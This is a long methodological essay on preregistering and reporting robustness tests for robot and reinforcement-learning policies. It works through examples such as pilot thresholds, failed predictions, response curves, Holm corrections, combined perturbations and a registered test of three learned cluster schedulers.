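In *Embodiment-Classifier Guidance*, Han and Niranjani (2026) used pilot runs to choose which altered robot arms to test. They wanted to help π0, a vision-language-action policy, control arms that respond differently from the one it trained on, for example because of delayed commands or weak motors. Their guidance method nudges each planned movement towards movements that have succeeded on the new arm. An altered arm entered the full test only if π0 alone succeeded in 30% to 70% of 80 pilot episodes, which left room for guidance to raise or lower the success rate. After seeing one arm's pilot results, they raised the upper limit to 75%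 and admitted that arm.

Based on their published counts, guidance raised average success by 8.9 points across 12 combinations of task suite and altered controller. Two of the 12 come from the late entrant. Without them the average gain is 9.7 points, so the change made guidance look slightly worse.

A validity control is a run whose outcome the researchers already know. If it comes out wrong, something in the experiment is broken and the other results don't count. Khilji and colleagues' scheduler test had reproduction gates for this purpose.

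A policy that can't do its task may react weakly to the object's position, which looks like resistance to errors. Malili therefore used a "competence gate" to exclude failed policies from its verdicts. Because controls like this remove data, a reader should check whether they also change the answer. In one test, Malili gave policies a constant position error and measured how far it shifted their aim. The 15 included policies and the nine excluded ones all reacted more strongly than α implied, so the exclusions did not change the direction of this result.

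### A failed prediction and a gap in the rules

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studied an agent that must hold one quantity near zero while a second quantity, which the agent can't observe, keeps disturbing the first. A simple policy is nearly ideal for this task, but with some settings PPO, a standard learning algorithm, moves away from it to a policy that reacts far too strongly, which Gözel describes as having a high gain.

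An early draft of the paper attributed the loss of the good policy to exploration noise, the random variation a learner adds to its actions to try alternatives. PPO normally adjusts this noise itself, and the noise shrinks late in training. Gözel predicted that agents with a fixed noise level would keep the good policy, and froze the following rules before starting the runs.

| Item | Registered rule |
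|---|---|
| Keeps the good policy | Final cost between 0.20 and 0.27, and gain of 5 or less |
| Reacts too strongly | Gain above 5 for at least a million consecutive steps |
| Diverges | Final cost above 0.45 |
| Verdict | At least 3 of 5 training runs agree |
| First control: noise not fixed | Must fail, with a cost of at least 0.29 and a gain of at least 7 |
| Second control: learner looks further ahead | Must keep the good policy |

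The first control failed, which showed that there was a problem for fixed noise to solve. If the second had not succeeded, a software fault could have explained any failure.

Both controls passed, but the prediction failed in all five runs, with final costs from 0.344 to 0.360. A backup test with slower learning also failed in all five runs. In a second registered batch, Gözel predicted that fewer runs would react too strongly as the fixed noise increased: at least four of five at the lowest level, at least three at the next and at most one at the highest. The actual counts were two, three and two.

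The rules also didn't cover every outcome. In three of the five main runs, the gain rose and then fell towards zero while the cost stayed below the limit for divergence, which fitted none of the three categories. This didn't affect the verdict, because the prediction required runs to keep the good policy and none did. But if Gözel had predicted that the runs would react too strongly, only two would clearly have done so, and the verdict would have depended on how to count the other three. An "anything else" category, with a rule for counting it, would have covered these runs.

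Gözel saved the plan on a local computer and later published the project as a single snapshot without its history, so readers can't verify that the predictions came first. Gözel acknowledges this but replies that both predictions failed by wide margins and that anyone can rerun the tests with the published code and limits. That is a good answer, but the failures are not a reason to trust the dates. The failed idea was a rival to the paper's own explanation, so its failure helped the paper's case.

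### A list of every verdict

Malili's appendix lists 28 registered tests and analysis plans from 24 September to 10 October 2026, with the time, question, verdict and main numbers for each. Four have an overall verdict of "fail". The list leaves out three earlier registrations on simple tasks, but a note below it mentions them. The table shows six of the 28. "Error" is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and observed values on a scale from 0 to 1.

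| Registered (UTC) | Question | Main numbers | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September, 19:14 | Does a standard formula predict success on two toy tasks? | Error 0.29 over 20 configurations | Fail |
| 24 September, 22:16 | The same, after repairs | Error 0.11 over 14 new configurations (0.30 for a simpler prediction) | Pass |
| 1 October, 03:55 | Does a more complex version beat the simpler prediction? | Improvement of 0.029, needed 0.03 | Fail |
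| 4 October, 06:33 | Does the formula predict α on a realistic task? | Error 0.245, limit 0.15 | Fail |
| 9 October, 17:56 | Do differences between states explain the remaining errors? | Errors cut by 48%, needed 50% | Not explained |
| 10 October, 03:51 | Does α predict success? | 75.8% and 37.5%, predicted 76.0% and 40.2% | Confirmed |

Malili registered the repaired test three hours after registering the one that failed. In between, Malili settled on a fixed procedure for training the policies and added a missing depth measurement for one of the two robots. The repaired test's pass is credible because the 14 configurations were new and the error was about a third of the simpler prediction's. A repeat with more training runs gave 0.102. A pass on the second attempt is still weaker evidence than a pass on the first, since a researcher who keeps repairing and retesting will eventually pass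 by luck, but readers can allow for this because the failure is on the list.

Two of the failures show the value of a fixed threshold. Without one, an improvement of 0.029 would probably have been reported as "about 0.03", and a cut of 48% as "about half". But a result just inside a limit is no more convincing than one just outside it. Malili also tested whether policies trust their own estimate of an object's position too much. The score of 1.27 was under the limit of 1.3, so the verdict was "calibrated", but leaving out two truncated estimates would have raised the score to 1.52. The verdict includes the words "at the margin", and the numbers deserve more weight than the label.

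### Rules added midway

Han and Niranjani registered a further test of eight altered arms, six of them with changed controllers. An arm would pass if guidance raised its success rate by at least 5 points and the confidence interval for the increase lay above zero. They would claim that guidance helps with controller changes if at least four of those six arms passed.

Three of the six arms met the criterion, with gains of 27 to 35.5 points, so the claim failed. On two others, π0 already succeeded in over 98% of episodes without guidance and did slightly worse with it. The sixth arm gained 12.5 points, with an interval above zero, and would have been the fourth to meet the criterion. But π0 alone had succeeded in only 17.5% of episodes on that arm, and a registered rule excluded arms below 30%. Without that written rule, it would have been easy to justify counting the sixth arm.

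After the first five arms, Han and Niranjani added two rules for stopping early, based only on practice tasks. The rules stopped two arms before the main episodes. Han and Niranjani counted both as not meeting the criterion, the least favourable treatment for their method. They also note that their second rule would have stopped the two near-perfect arms, hiding that guidance made one of them significantly worse.

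They showed similar restraint with a rule for deciding when to use guidance. Under the registered version, guidance was to be used only if it raised success on practice tasks by at least 10 points. The rule had to be right in at least seven of eight clear cases, but it was right in five. A margin of 5 points would have been right in seven, but they did not adopt it because they had found it after seeing the results.

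### Reporting deviations and repairing a test

Nosek and colleagues call a registration "a plan, not a prison". They advise researchers to depart from it when doing so improves the study, but to report the planned result beside the new one, list every deviation in a table and account for every planned analysis. To judge a change, readers also need to know what the researchers had already seen when they made it. Han and Niranjani disclose enough to fill in such a table.

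| Change | What they had already seen | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot limit raised from 70% to 75% | The pilot for the arm it admitted | Average gain of 8.9 points with that arm, 9.7 without it |
| Two stopping rules added | Results for five of the eight arms | Two arms have no result and count as misses |
| Two inconclusive tests repeated | First gains of 7 and 6.5 points | Second gains of 13.5 and 12.5 points; the 8.9-point average uses only first runs |

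The repeats are the hardest to judge, because repeating only disappointing tests can make a weak effect look strong by luck while leaving lucky successes unchecked. Han and Niranjani also repeated three successful tests, and all three gains shrank, from 17 to 14.5 points, 14 to 12 and 12 to 7. The inconclusive tests they repeated came out higher, as one would expect if luck had played some part in both sets of first results. Averaging the two runs of each test is fairer than quoting either alone.

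A repaired test needs new data when someone chose the repair after seeing the results and the choice could change the verdict. Correcting code that doesn't match the written rule doesn't require new data, because the rule already determines the answer. Fixing Gözel's missing category didn't require new data either, because the prediction failed however one counts the three odd runs.

One of Malili's repairs did need new data. A registered formula predicted a bias of −0.111 for one type of policy, but the measured bias was −0.008. Malili found that the formula used the wrong variance, and the corrected version fitted well. But Malili had found the correction using those same measurements, so the original verdict stood, with the better fit labelled post hoc. Malili then registered the corrected formula for a second type of policy, where it predicted biases of −0.007 and −0.003 along two axes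 and the measurements were −0.004 and −0.003. These values are so close to zero that the test can't distinguish the formula from no bias. Malili registered the original formula at 17:56 and the corrected one at 17:59. Three minutes is possible for a short calculation on existing policies, but it is short enough to question, and readers can see the gap only because the list gives the times.

Suppose the workshop's owner finishes the test and decides the 30-second limit was too short. Rescoring the same episodes at 40 seconds would be exploratory. To get a new verdict, the owner should register the new limit and draw 400 of the 1,100 starting states that the first test left unused. If the owner ran two such retests after disappointing results, the chance of at least one false difference across the three tests would be about 14% instead of 5%. Reporting all three tests lets readers account for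 that higher chance.

### Objections and replies

The strongest published criticism is that registration does not improve a badly conceived test. In *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?*, Szollosi, Kellen and colleagues (2020) argue that the value of a statistical test depends entirely on how well the statistical model matches the underlying theory. They also argue that registration neither solves the statistical problems nor leads people to think more carefully about their theories.

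They are right about relevance, since registering a 20-degree test doesn't make it relevant to a tripod that stops at 3 degrees. Even a relevant, successful prediction may not show why a policy fails. Malili's α predicted success closely, but the amount of error in training predicted it equally well, so the test doesn't show which of the two causes the failures. In a reply from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, some defenders concede the general point that applied work is "only as good as the underlying theories".

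Their argument is less convincing on the statistics. Szollosi and colleagues say, in a line quoted by Lakens (2025), that "theories, not random selection, dictate what comparisons are necessary". If a theory specified one operator and one magnitude, there would be little left to select. But no theory of robot arms implies that a tester should compare two policies at 2 degrees and not at 5, and a tester free to pick among 20 cells can find a false winner more often than not. *Why preregistration is not redundant* (2019) defends registration as harm reduction, which is about right here. Registration limits the damage from picking results afterwards, but the tester still has to choose a perturbation that matters.

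A second objection is that researchers can write the plan after running the test in secret. The Psychonomic Society's *Preregistration of a forking path* says that registration shows "without doubt" that nobody chose the analysis to suit the data. This is too strong even for psychology, where a secret first run would require a second set of participants, and much too strong for simulated robots, which a researcher can test overnight on a computer. None of the three 2026 records rules out a secret run, because all rely on dates that the researchers recorded themselves. A public random draw or a hidden test would have made such a run harder.

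Registration also takes time. In a survey of 288 researchers that Lakens summarises, 62% had used pre-registration, and respondents named time as the main barrier. Nosek and colleagues say planning is hard because researchers must think through many outcomes that will never happen. They recommend starting with an incomplete plan and reusing standard rules across studies. Registration probably takes less time for simulated tests, where much of the plan is already in the code. Malili produced the 28 entries in just over two weeks, with the AI model Claude writing most of the text and code.

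The last objection is that registration discourages exploration. Bayesian Spectacles' *Don't Interfere with my Art* describes conference talks suggesting that registration has little to offer researchers who build models by trying out ideas. Nosek and colleagues reply that registration only separates planned from unplanned work, and that unplanned discoveries are valuable too. Researchers may still avoid exploring if reviewers hold the label "exploratory" against a paper. Registration didn't stop Malili from running a series of diagnostic tests to find out why the standard formula had failed on the realistic task. The resulting explanation led to a new formula, and all ten of its registered predictions then held.

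## Testing across a range of magnitudes

A result from a single anchor applies only to that magnitude. The workshop's owner may find that policy A beats policy B with the tripod turned 2 degrees and still not know which would win at 1 degree or at 5. Testing at several magnitudes can settle this, but it takes more episodes and makes it more likely that one policy will beat the other at some magnitude by chance.

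### Response curves and crossings

A response curve plots performance against magnitude. In an invented example, policy A's success rate is 0.95 − 0.10m and policy B's is 0.85 − 0.04m, where the magnitude m runs from 0 to 5. A starts higher but loses 10 percentage points per unit of magnitude, compared with only 4 for B.

| Magnitude m | A | B | A's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | +10 |
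| 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | +4 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | −2 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 | −8 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.69 | −14 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | −20 |

A's curve, 0.95 − 0.10m, crosses B's, 0.85 − 0.04m, at m = 0.10/0.06, or about 1.67. A tester would report a 4-point win for A with the anchor at 1, but a 20-point win for B with the anchor at 5. Over magnitudes 1 to 5, A averages 0.65 and B 0.73.

*How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020) also shows that the ranking of classifiers at one perturbation threshold can depend heavily on the threshold, and recommends comparing whole curves of robustness across thresholds. For adversarial perturbations this takes a lot of computation, because the tester has to search for the smallest harmful change to each input, whereas a tester who uses fixed perturbations only has to run more episodes.

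Measured curves also cross. In Cui and colleagues' tests, π0.5 and NORA swapped rank as the wrist camera shifted further, and Khilji and colleagues found a reversal under lag for Decima, a learned job scheduler. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Model and Measurement Uncertainty* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers enough magnitudes to show roughly where a crossing lies. It compares treatment schedules for prostate cancer on 1,000 simulated patients. Under continuous treatment, the patient takes the drug every month, while under a rule called AT50, the patient stops when a blood marker falls below half its starting value and resumes when it has climbed back. The pauses let drug-sensitive cancer cells survive and compete with resistant ones.

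The perturbation changes how strongly the cells compete and how fast they grow. Its magnitude, the radius, is the share of months in which an adversary picks these parameters from 32 fixed settings. In the remaining months, they are drawn at random. The table gives the average number of months before the cancer progressed.

| Radius | AT50 | Continuous treatment | AT50's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.04 | 16.11 | +2.93 |
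| 0.1 | 19.13 | 16.04 | +3.09 |
| 0.25 | 17.92 | 15.68 | +2.24 |
| 0.5 | 15.51 | 14.56 | +0.95 |
| 1 | 11.65 | 12.72 | −1.07 |

A straight line between the last two rows puts the crossing at about 0.74, but with no radius tested in between, it could lie anywhere from 0.5 to 1. The order also reversed between 0.5 and 1 on a second set of 32 settings, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Xie and colleagues trained a separate adversary against each schedule, so above radius 0 the table compares the schedules under their own worst cases, not under identical perturbations.

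A sweep can also show that a result does not depend on the magnitude. In *Robust POMDP Framework for Lung Cancer Screening Problems*, Li, Toumazis and Xiang (2026) simulated heavy smokers from the age of 50 under two policies that decide each year whether to order a lung scan. One is an existing tool, ENGAGE, which assumes its model of cancer progression is correct, and the other is a new policy that allows for errors in that model. They multiplied the model's progression parameters by random factors, at seven intensities from 0.05 to 3.00, and scored the policies in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year.

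With its best setting, the new policy beat ENGAGE at all seven intensities. For women, its lead grew from 0.0397 years at the mildest intensity to 0.0584 at the strongest (about two weeks to three). For men, it stayed between 0.0419 and 0.0490 with no clear trend. Li and colleagues chose that setting partly based on its results in these simulations, which biases the comparison slightly in its favor, but other settings also beat ENGAGE at every intensity.

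A tester shouldn't assume that scores always fall as a perturbation gets more intense. Under ENGAGE, the men's scores rose from 21.17 years at the mildest intensity to 21.26 at the strongest. The random factors average 1 at every intensity, so a wider spread produces slower cancers as well as faster ones, and the gains from the slow ones may outweigh the losses from the fast ones.

### Scaled draws, fresh draws and paired episodes

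Many operators have a random part, such as the direction of a camera turn or the noise at each step. The tester can make one draw per episode and multiply it by each magnitude, or make a new draw at every magnitude. In the workshop, if the tester scales a single draw, an episode run with a 2-degree camera turn to the left is also run with turns of 5, 10 and 20 degrees to the left.

Scaling the same perturbations gives a smoother curve than drawing new ones at each magnitude. Suppose a policy's true success rate falls from 80% at one magnitude to 78% at the next. With 100 new episodes at each, the difference between the observed rates has a standard error of 5.8 percentage points, so the curve will appear to rise about a third of the time. If the same 100 episodes are run at both magnitudes and only six change outcome, four from success to failure and two from failure to success, the standard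 error is about 2.4 points.

Fresh draws at each magnitude sample more directions than a single scaled set. If a small scaled set happens to contain mostly left turns, and the policy copes better with left turns, the whole curve will be too high. With fresh draws, the imbalance varies from one magnitude to the next, so the average over magnitudes is more accurate. For most sweeps, the best choice is a large, balanced set of scaled draws, like the workshop's equal numbers of left and right turns. Reworded instructions have no number to scale, so the tester needs a separate fixed list for each level.

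Both policies should face the same starting states and the same draws, whichever method the tester uses. The lung-screening results show how much this helps. At the strongest intensity, the 95% interval for deaths from lung cancer per 100,000 women was 3,028 to 3,382 under ENGAGE and 2,989 to 3,345 under the new policy, an almost complete overlap. But Li and colleagues ran both policies on the same 300 perturbed models, so they could subtract one count from the other within each model. The new policy averaged 38 fewer deaths, with an interval of 26 to 50. The subtraction cancels differences between the models, which caused most of the uncertainty in the separate counts.

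Pairing also shows which episodes changed, which overall success rates do not. In *Back on Track*, Crosby, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested an add-on that monitors π0.5 and briefly takes over when the robot stops making progress. Both episodes in a pair had the same starting state and the same seed for the policy's random choices, so they ran identically until the add-on took over. In 3,000 pairs, the add-on turned 369 failures into successes and 102 successes into failures, raising the success rate from 72.6% to 81.5%. If the pairs are treated as one simple random sample, the gain has a standard error of 0.7 points. With the same number of unpaired episodes, the standard error would have been 1.1 points, and reducing it to 0.7 would have taken more than twice as many episodes.

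### Registering the sweep

In the example registration for the workshop, the tester reaches a verdict only at the anchor, and the other magnitudes are exploratory. A tester who wants to reach verdicts at several magnitudes or claim a crossing has to register more. For the invented policies A and B, the plan might contain these entries.

- The grid is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, with 400 episodes per policy at each magnitude.
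- The realistic range is 0 to 3, based on measurements at the site.
- Magnitudes 4 and 5 are stress points. Their results go in a separate table, with no verdict, and do not enter any average.
- The tests compare A with B at 0, 1, 2 and 3, with a correction that keeps the overall chance of a false win at 5%.
- The tester will announce a reversal only if A wins a corrected test at one magnitude in the realistic range and B wins one at another.

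Separating the stress points keeps the result from depending on whether they are included in the average. Over the grid from 0 to 3, A averages 0.80 and B averages 0.79. Adding the stress points lowers the averages to 0.70 for A and 0.75 for B, which reverses their order.

The reversal rule is strict because noisy curves often cross. When Crosby and colleagues increased the random displacement of objects from 10 to 15 cm on one task, the add-on's 5-point gain became a 1-point loss. The 15 cm result rests on only 100 episodes, so that loss is no evidence that the add-on had become harmful. In their real-robot trials, success with the add-on was 43.5% when the arm's starting configuration was off by 4 to 6.5 degrees and 70.6% at 6.5 to 9 degrees. These percentages correspond to 10 of 23 trials and 12 of 17, so few that the 27-point difference is less than two standard errors.

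The grid also has to be finer near an expected crossing. If the tester expects one near 2, magnitudes of 1.5 and 2.5 are more useful than another stress point. The estimated crossing will still be uncertain. A's lead changes by only 6 points per unit of m near the crossing, and with 400 episodes per policy the standard error of the lead is about 3 points, so an error of that size moves the estimate by half a unit. The tester should therefore report a range for the crossing.

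### Correcting for several tests

The stricter threshold suggested earlier for 20 cells came from the Bonferroni correction, which divides 5% by the number of tests. For four tests, the threshold is 1.25%. The Holm correction gives the same protection but misses fewer real differences. The tester sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, then compares the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, and so on. At the first p-value above its threshold, the tester stops and declares no difference for that test and the rest. This protection holds even when the tests are correlated, as they are when neighbouring magnitudes use the same starting states.

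If the 400 episodes per policy give exactly the success rates in the formulas, an ordinary unpaired test gives the following p-values, sorted by size.

| Magnitude | A | B | p-value | Holm threshold | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.000002 | 0.0125 | A is better |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.014 | 0.0167 | B is better |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.025 | No difference shown |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.51 | – | No difference shown |

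A wins at magnitude 0 and B wins at magnitude 3, so the tester can report a reversal somewhere between them. Under the Bonferroni correction, the p-value of 0.014 would have missed the 0.0125 threshold, and the tester could not have reported a reversal. Because the choice of correction can change the conclusion, the plan has to name it in advance. A's real 4-point lead at magnitude 1 goes undetected either way. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,400 unpaired episodes per policy even without a correction, or fewer with pairing.

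### Summarising a curve in one number

Readers often want a single score, and for policies A and B the choice of score decides the winner.

| Summary | A | B | Favours | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the grid, 1 to 5 | 0.65 | 0.73 | B | Where the curves cross |
| Average over the grid, 0 to 3 | 0.80 | 0.79 | A | Where the curves cross |
| Area under the curve, 0 to 5 | 3.50 | 3.75 | B | Which magnitudes contributed most |
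| Worst case, 0 to 5 | 0.45 | 0.65 | B | All milder conditions |
| Largest m with success of at least 0.80 | 1.50 | 1.25 | A | What happens beyond that point |
| Largest m with a loss of at most 0.10 | 1.00 | 2.50 | B | How good the policy was to start with |

An average over a grid of magnitudes depends on how the grid is spaced. AT50's lead over continuous treatment averages 1.63 months over the five radii, but four of those radii are at or below 0.5. The area under the lead curve, which weights each part of the range by its width, is 1.07 months. The area still gives all magnitudes equal weight, even if some are more common than others. If measurements show that m is 0 on 60% of days, 1 on 25%, 2 on 10% and 3 on 5%, the buyer can weight the success rates by those shares. A then succeeds on 89% of attempts and B on 83%, and these two rates matter more to this buyer than any figure in the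 table.

Averages also hide differences between patients. At radius 0.5, AT50 delayed progression by an average of 0.95 months compared with continuous treatment, yet 51% of simulated patients progressed more than three months sooner under AT50.

The worst case is the right summary when one failure would do serious harm, but for a falling curve it is just the result at the end of the range. *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs* (2026) instead fits an S-shaped curve to each network's results and builds an index from the points where pairs of curves cross. A network scores 1 if it is more robust than every other across the whole range. Before comparing the curves, the method removes each one's height and keeps only its shape. A network that is less accurate at every noise level can therefore have the higher index if its accuracy declines later in the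 range.

### The largest tolerable deviation

The largest tolerable magnitude is easy to explain to a buyer, and for some problems a computer can calculate it without a sweep. Kraske, Ho and colleagues (2026) do this for partially observable Markov decision processes in *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations*. In such a problem, the controller sees only readings that depend on the true state with known probabilities. The deviation δ is the most that any of those probabilities may change. If a sensor reports smooth sand correctly 90% of the time, δ = 0.05 allows that rate to be anywhere from 85% to 95%.

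Let V₀ be the policy's expected score with the original probabilities and V(Z) its score with altered probabilities Z. For a chosen loss Δ, the method finds

the largest δ such that V₀ − V(Z) ≤ Δ for every Z within δ of the original.

The policy stays fixed throughout, so the method applies to both learned and hand-written policies, provided they have finite memory.

The calculation is practical because the worst-case loss never falls as δ grows. Every set of probabilities within 0.1 of the original is also within 0.2. A computer can therefore find the largest acceptable δ by repeatedly halving the search range. It tries δ = 0.5, then 0.75 if the worst-case loss is acceptable or 0.25 if not, and so on. After 24 halvings, it has located the limit to within one ten-millionth, the tolerance Kraske and colleagues use.

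The tolerable deviation depends on whether the sensor's error is fixed or can vary with what has happened so far. In the paper's example, a rover decides whether to cross a patch of sand. It can cross large, smooth grains or small, angular ones, and gets stuck in anything else. Suppose the grains are large and angular. If the rover has read the size correctly, misreading the texture as smooth sends it into the sand. If it has misread the size as small, the same texture error keeps it safe, because small, smooth grains are also impassable. A fixed texture error therefore harms the rover in only one of these situations, while an error that varies with the size reading can harm it in both. The tolerable deviation for varying errors is never larger than for fixed ones. It is also much quicker to compute, so it serves as a cautious estimate for a sensor with a fixed fault.

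The method handles problems with tens of thousands of states, but it needs a complete list of states, readings and probabilities. Nobody has such a list for a robot that works from camera images, so a tester has to estimate the limit from a grid of magnitudes. Searching the grid by halving is risky because an ordinary response curve can rise as well as fall. It is safer to test the whole grid and report the largest magnitude for which the policy met the threshold at that magnitude and every smaller one tested.

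Worst cases measured with a trained adversary need similar care because they may be too optimistic. In the cancer simulation, the adversary at radius 0.1 could have reproduced the random draws of radius 0, so AT50's true worst case can't be better at 0.1 than at 0. But the measured figure rose from 19.04 to 19.13 months, either because the adversary had not found the most harmful choices or because of sampling error.

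### Several perturbations at once

A response curve covers one operator, but a robot may face a turned camera, dim light and a weak motor at once. Sawada and Kasahara used paired tests to study such combinations. They used 400 cases at each of LIBERO-CTRL's three severity levels, with ten starting states for each of the 40 tasks. For every case, they fixed one perturbation of each of six kinds, then ran the case seven times, once with each perturbation alone and once with all six together at the same values.

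An emergent failure is a case in which the policy succeeds under each perturbation alone but fails under all six together. A compensated success is a case in which the policy fails under at least one perturbation alone but succeeds under all six together. The rover's two misreadings illustrate how faults can cancel in this way.

Sawada and Kasahara use six invented cases to illustrate the three success rates that describe the results. Three of the perturbations each cause one failure in the six cases, for a success rate of 5/6, and the other three cause none.

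- If failures under different perturbations were independent, the share of cases that survive all six separate tests would be (5/6)³ × 1³ = 0.579.
- The three failures fall on three different cases, so only three of the six cases survive every separate test. The actual share is 3/6 = 0.500.
- With all six perturbations together, two cases succeed, a rate of 2/6 = 0.333.

The first drop, from 0.579 to 0.500, comes from which cases fail. If all three failures had fallen on the same case, the second figure would have been 5/6, or 0.833. The second drop, from 0.500 to 0.333, comes from combining the perturbations and is a net loss of one success. That could mean one emergent failure and no compensated successes, two and one, or three and two. The rates alone don't determine whether one, three or five of the six cases changed outcome.

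Many outcomes changed in the real tests. The table shows four of the 18 combinations of policy and level, with the net change in percentage points and its 95% interval. VLA-JEPA is a policy that also learns to predict future states.

| Policy and level | Emergent failures | Compensated successes | Outcomes changed | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, level 2 | 13.50% | 13.75% | 27.25% | +0.25 (−6.00 to +6.51) |
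| UniVLA, level 1 | 16.50% | 12.50% | 29.00% | −4.00 (−10.00 to +2.25) |
| π0.5, level 2 | 20.25% | 13.25% | 33.50% | −7.00 (−13.50 to −0.50) |
| VLA-JEPA, level 2 | 22.75% | 11.75% | 34.50% | −11.00 (−19.50 to −2.75) |

For OpenVLA-OFT, the two kinds of change cancel almost exactly. Comparing only the rates would suggest that combining the perturbations made no difference, although 109 of the 400 cases changed outcome. VLA-JEPA at level 2 had the largest share, 34.5%. At level 1, VLA-JEPA failed in only 13% of cases with all six perturbations, but three-quarters of those failures were emergent, so testing each perturbation separately would not have revealed them.

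The intervals are wide because the ten cases in each task tend to succeed or fail together. Sawada and Kasahara allowed for this by resampling whole tasks. Treating the 400 cases as independent would have understated the margin of error on VLA-JEPA's net change, giving about 6 points on either side instead of about 8.

Of the 18 intervals for the net change, ten exclude zero. If combining perturbations never had a net effect, about one would exclude zero by chance, so most of the ten are probably real, but the weaker ones are doubtful. At level 2, the intervals correspond to p-values of roughly 0.035 for π0.5 and 0.005 for SmolVLA, a smaller policy. Neither result would pass a Holm correction over 18 tests. When the researchers repeated the tests with a new random seed, the net change for π0.5 shrank from −7 to −3 points and SmolVLA's interval no longer excluded zero. VLA-JEPA's result at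 level 2, with a p-value of about 0.01, would also fail the correction, but it held up in the repeat.

Some of the changed outcomes may be luck, because three of the six policies, including π0.5 and VLA-JEPA, choose their actions partly at random. A policy with a 95% chance of success in every episode, whatever the perturbation, would pass all six separate tests in 0.95⁶, or 74%, of cases. About 4% of cases would then count as emergent failures and 25% as compensated successes, so 29% would appear to change outcome by chance alone. The repeat doesn't rule this out, because the total rates would stay similar even if different cases changed each time. But this kind of luck can't explain all the changes. It produces far more compensated successes than emergent failures, and VLA-JEPA had the opposite pattern. UniVLA and OpenVLA-OFT don't choose actions at random, and more than a quarter of their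 cases changed too.

Running some cases twice with the same perturbations but different policy seeds would measure how often outcomes change by chance. The workshop's owner could include this in a test of a blow to the bench that turns the camera and shifts the arm's base. The owner would run each starting state with the camera turned, with the base shifted, with both, and with both again under a new seed. With only two faults, any emergent failure comes from that pair.

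## A registered test of three learned schedulers

Researchers have built learned controllers for computing clusters for more than ten years, but operators don't use them at scale. The usual explanation is that learned controllers cope badly with the late, noisy measurements and changing workloads of real clusters. In a study published in June 2026, Khilji and colleagues tested this explanation on three well-known systems. They registered nine predictions, each stating that a learned controller would do worse than its hand-written comparator under a particular perturbation. Seven of the predictions failed, but Khilji and colleagues don't conclude that the learned controllers are robust, because several of the apparent wins came from fragile comparators or from the way the test worked.

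### The controllers and their comparators

*Resource Management with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2016) describes DeepRM, a small neural network that decides which waiting job a cluster should start next. Its input shows how much processor and memory capacity is booked over the next 20 time steps, and the requirements of up to ten waiting jobs. It picks one job at a time, and the clock advances only when the network selects the wait action or picks a job that doesn't fit.

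DeepRM's score is slowdown, the time from a job's arrival to its completion divided by the job's running time. A two-step job that finishes six steps after arriving has a slowdown of 3. DeepRM is compared with Tetris\*, a hand-written rule that favours short jobs and jobs that fit the free capacity well. With the cluster loaded to 130% of its capacity, Mao and colleagues report an average slowdown of 2.81 for DeepRM and 4.59 for Tetris\*. DeepRM gains by holding back long jobs even when there is room for them, so that short jobs arriving soon afterwards can start at once. The same version of DeepRM had a longer average completion time than Tetris\*, at 17.55 steps compared with 16.25.

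Decima, published in 2019 by a team that again included Mao and Alizadeh, schedules jobs made of several stages, some of which can't start until others finish. Its score is the average job completion time. The comparator divides the cluster's processors among the jobs and never reassigns them.

The third system runs applications in containers, which are packaged copies of a program that can be started and stopped quickly. *Horizontal and vertical scaling of container-based applications using reinforcement learning* (Rossi, Nardelli and Cardellini, 2019) describes controllers that change both the number of containers and the capacity of each. The version in the test stores what it has learned in a table and keeps learning while it runs. Its score is a penalty, with a weight of 0.90 on missing the promised service level, 0.09 on resources and 0.01 on reconfigurations. The comparator is a threshold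 rule, which adds containers when they are too busy and removes them when they are too idle. It was a natural choice because such rules come first in the list of existing solutions in *Autonomic Container Elasticity through Reinforcement Learning* (Rossi, 2018).

### Three perturbations and their anchors

The first perturbation was an observation lag, which gave both controllers old measurements. For Rossi's autoscaler the anchor was 10 seconds, which Khilji and colleagues took from 95th-percentile telemetry values for Borg, Google's cluster manager. They cite Verma, Pedrosa and colleagues (2015), *Large-scale cluster management at Google with Borg*, as their source. A typical Borg cluster has about 10,000 machines, so its delays may not apply to a small company's cluster. DeepRM's anchor was also 10, but its clock has no physical unit. If the number counts DeepRM's time steps, the lag is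 very long, because 80% of the jobs in the original experiments ran for only one to three steps. Decima's lag has its own scale, λ, and the anchor of 1.0 is the upper limit of the range for which its simulator is calibrated.

The second perturbation made a few jobs or requests much larger than the rest. For DeepRM and Rossi's autoscaler, Khilji and colleagues drew sizes from a Pareto distribution with α = 1.5, in which about 3% of draws are more than ten times the minimum and 0.1% are more than a hundred times. For Decima, they moved the workload halfway (w = 0.5) towards the heavier-tailed jobs in a production trace from Alibaba. Both controllers in a pair faced the same workload.

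The third perturbation attacked the learned controller's observations. For DeepRM and Decima, it shifted each input by up to ε = 0.05 in the direction most likely to change the network's choice. Rossi's autoscaler sorts its readings into buckets, so the attack pushed readings into the wrong bucket. The comparators still read the true state.

None of these perturbations delays the controller's actions. Verma and colleagues report that tasks in Borg start a median of about 25 seconds after submission, more than twice the lag in the test. An operator with similar start-up times would want the test to include that delay too.

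### Reproduction gates and paired runs

Each system first had to pass a reproduction gate, a validity control to check that it performed as published when nothing disturbed it.

DeepRM passed, with an average slowdown of 36.5 across 30 random seeds, compared with 61.0 for Tetris\*. Both values are much higher than in the 2016 paper, but DeepRM's slowdown was about 40% lower than Tetris\*'s in this test, close to the 39% in the original at 130% load. Rossi's autoscaler matched six published measurements to within 0.36%, well within the 15% the plan allowed.

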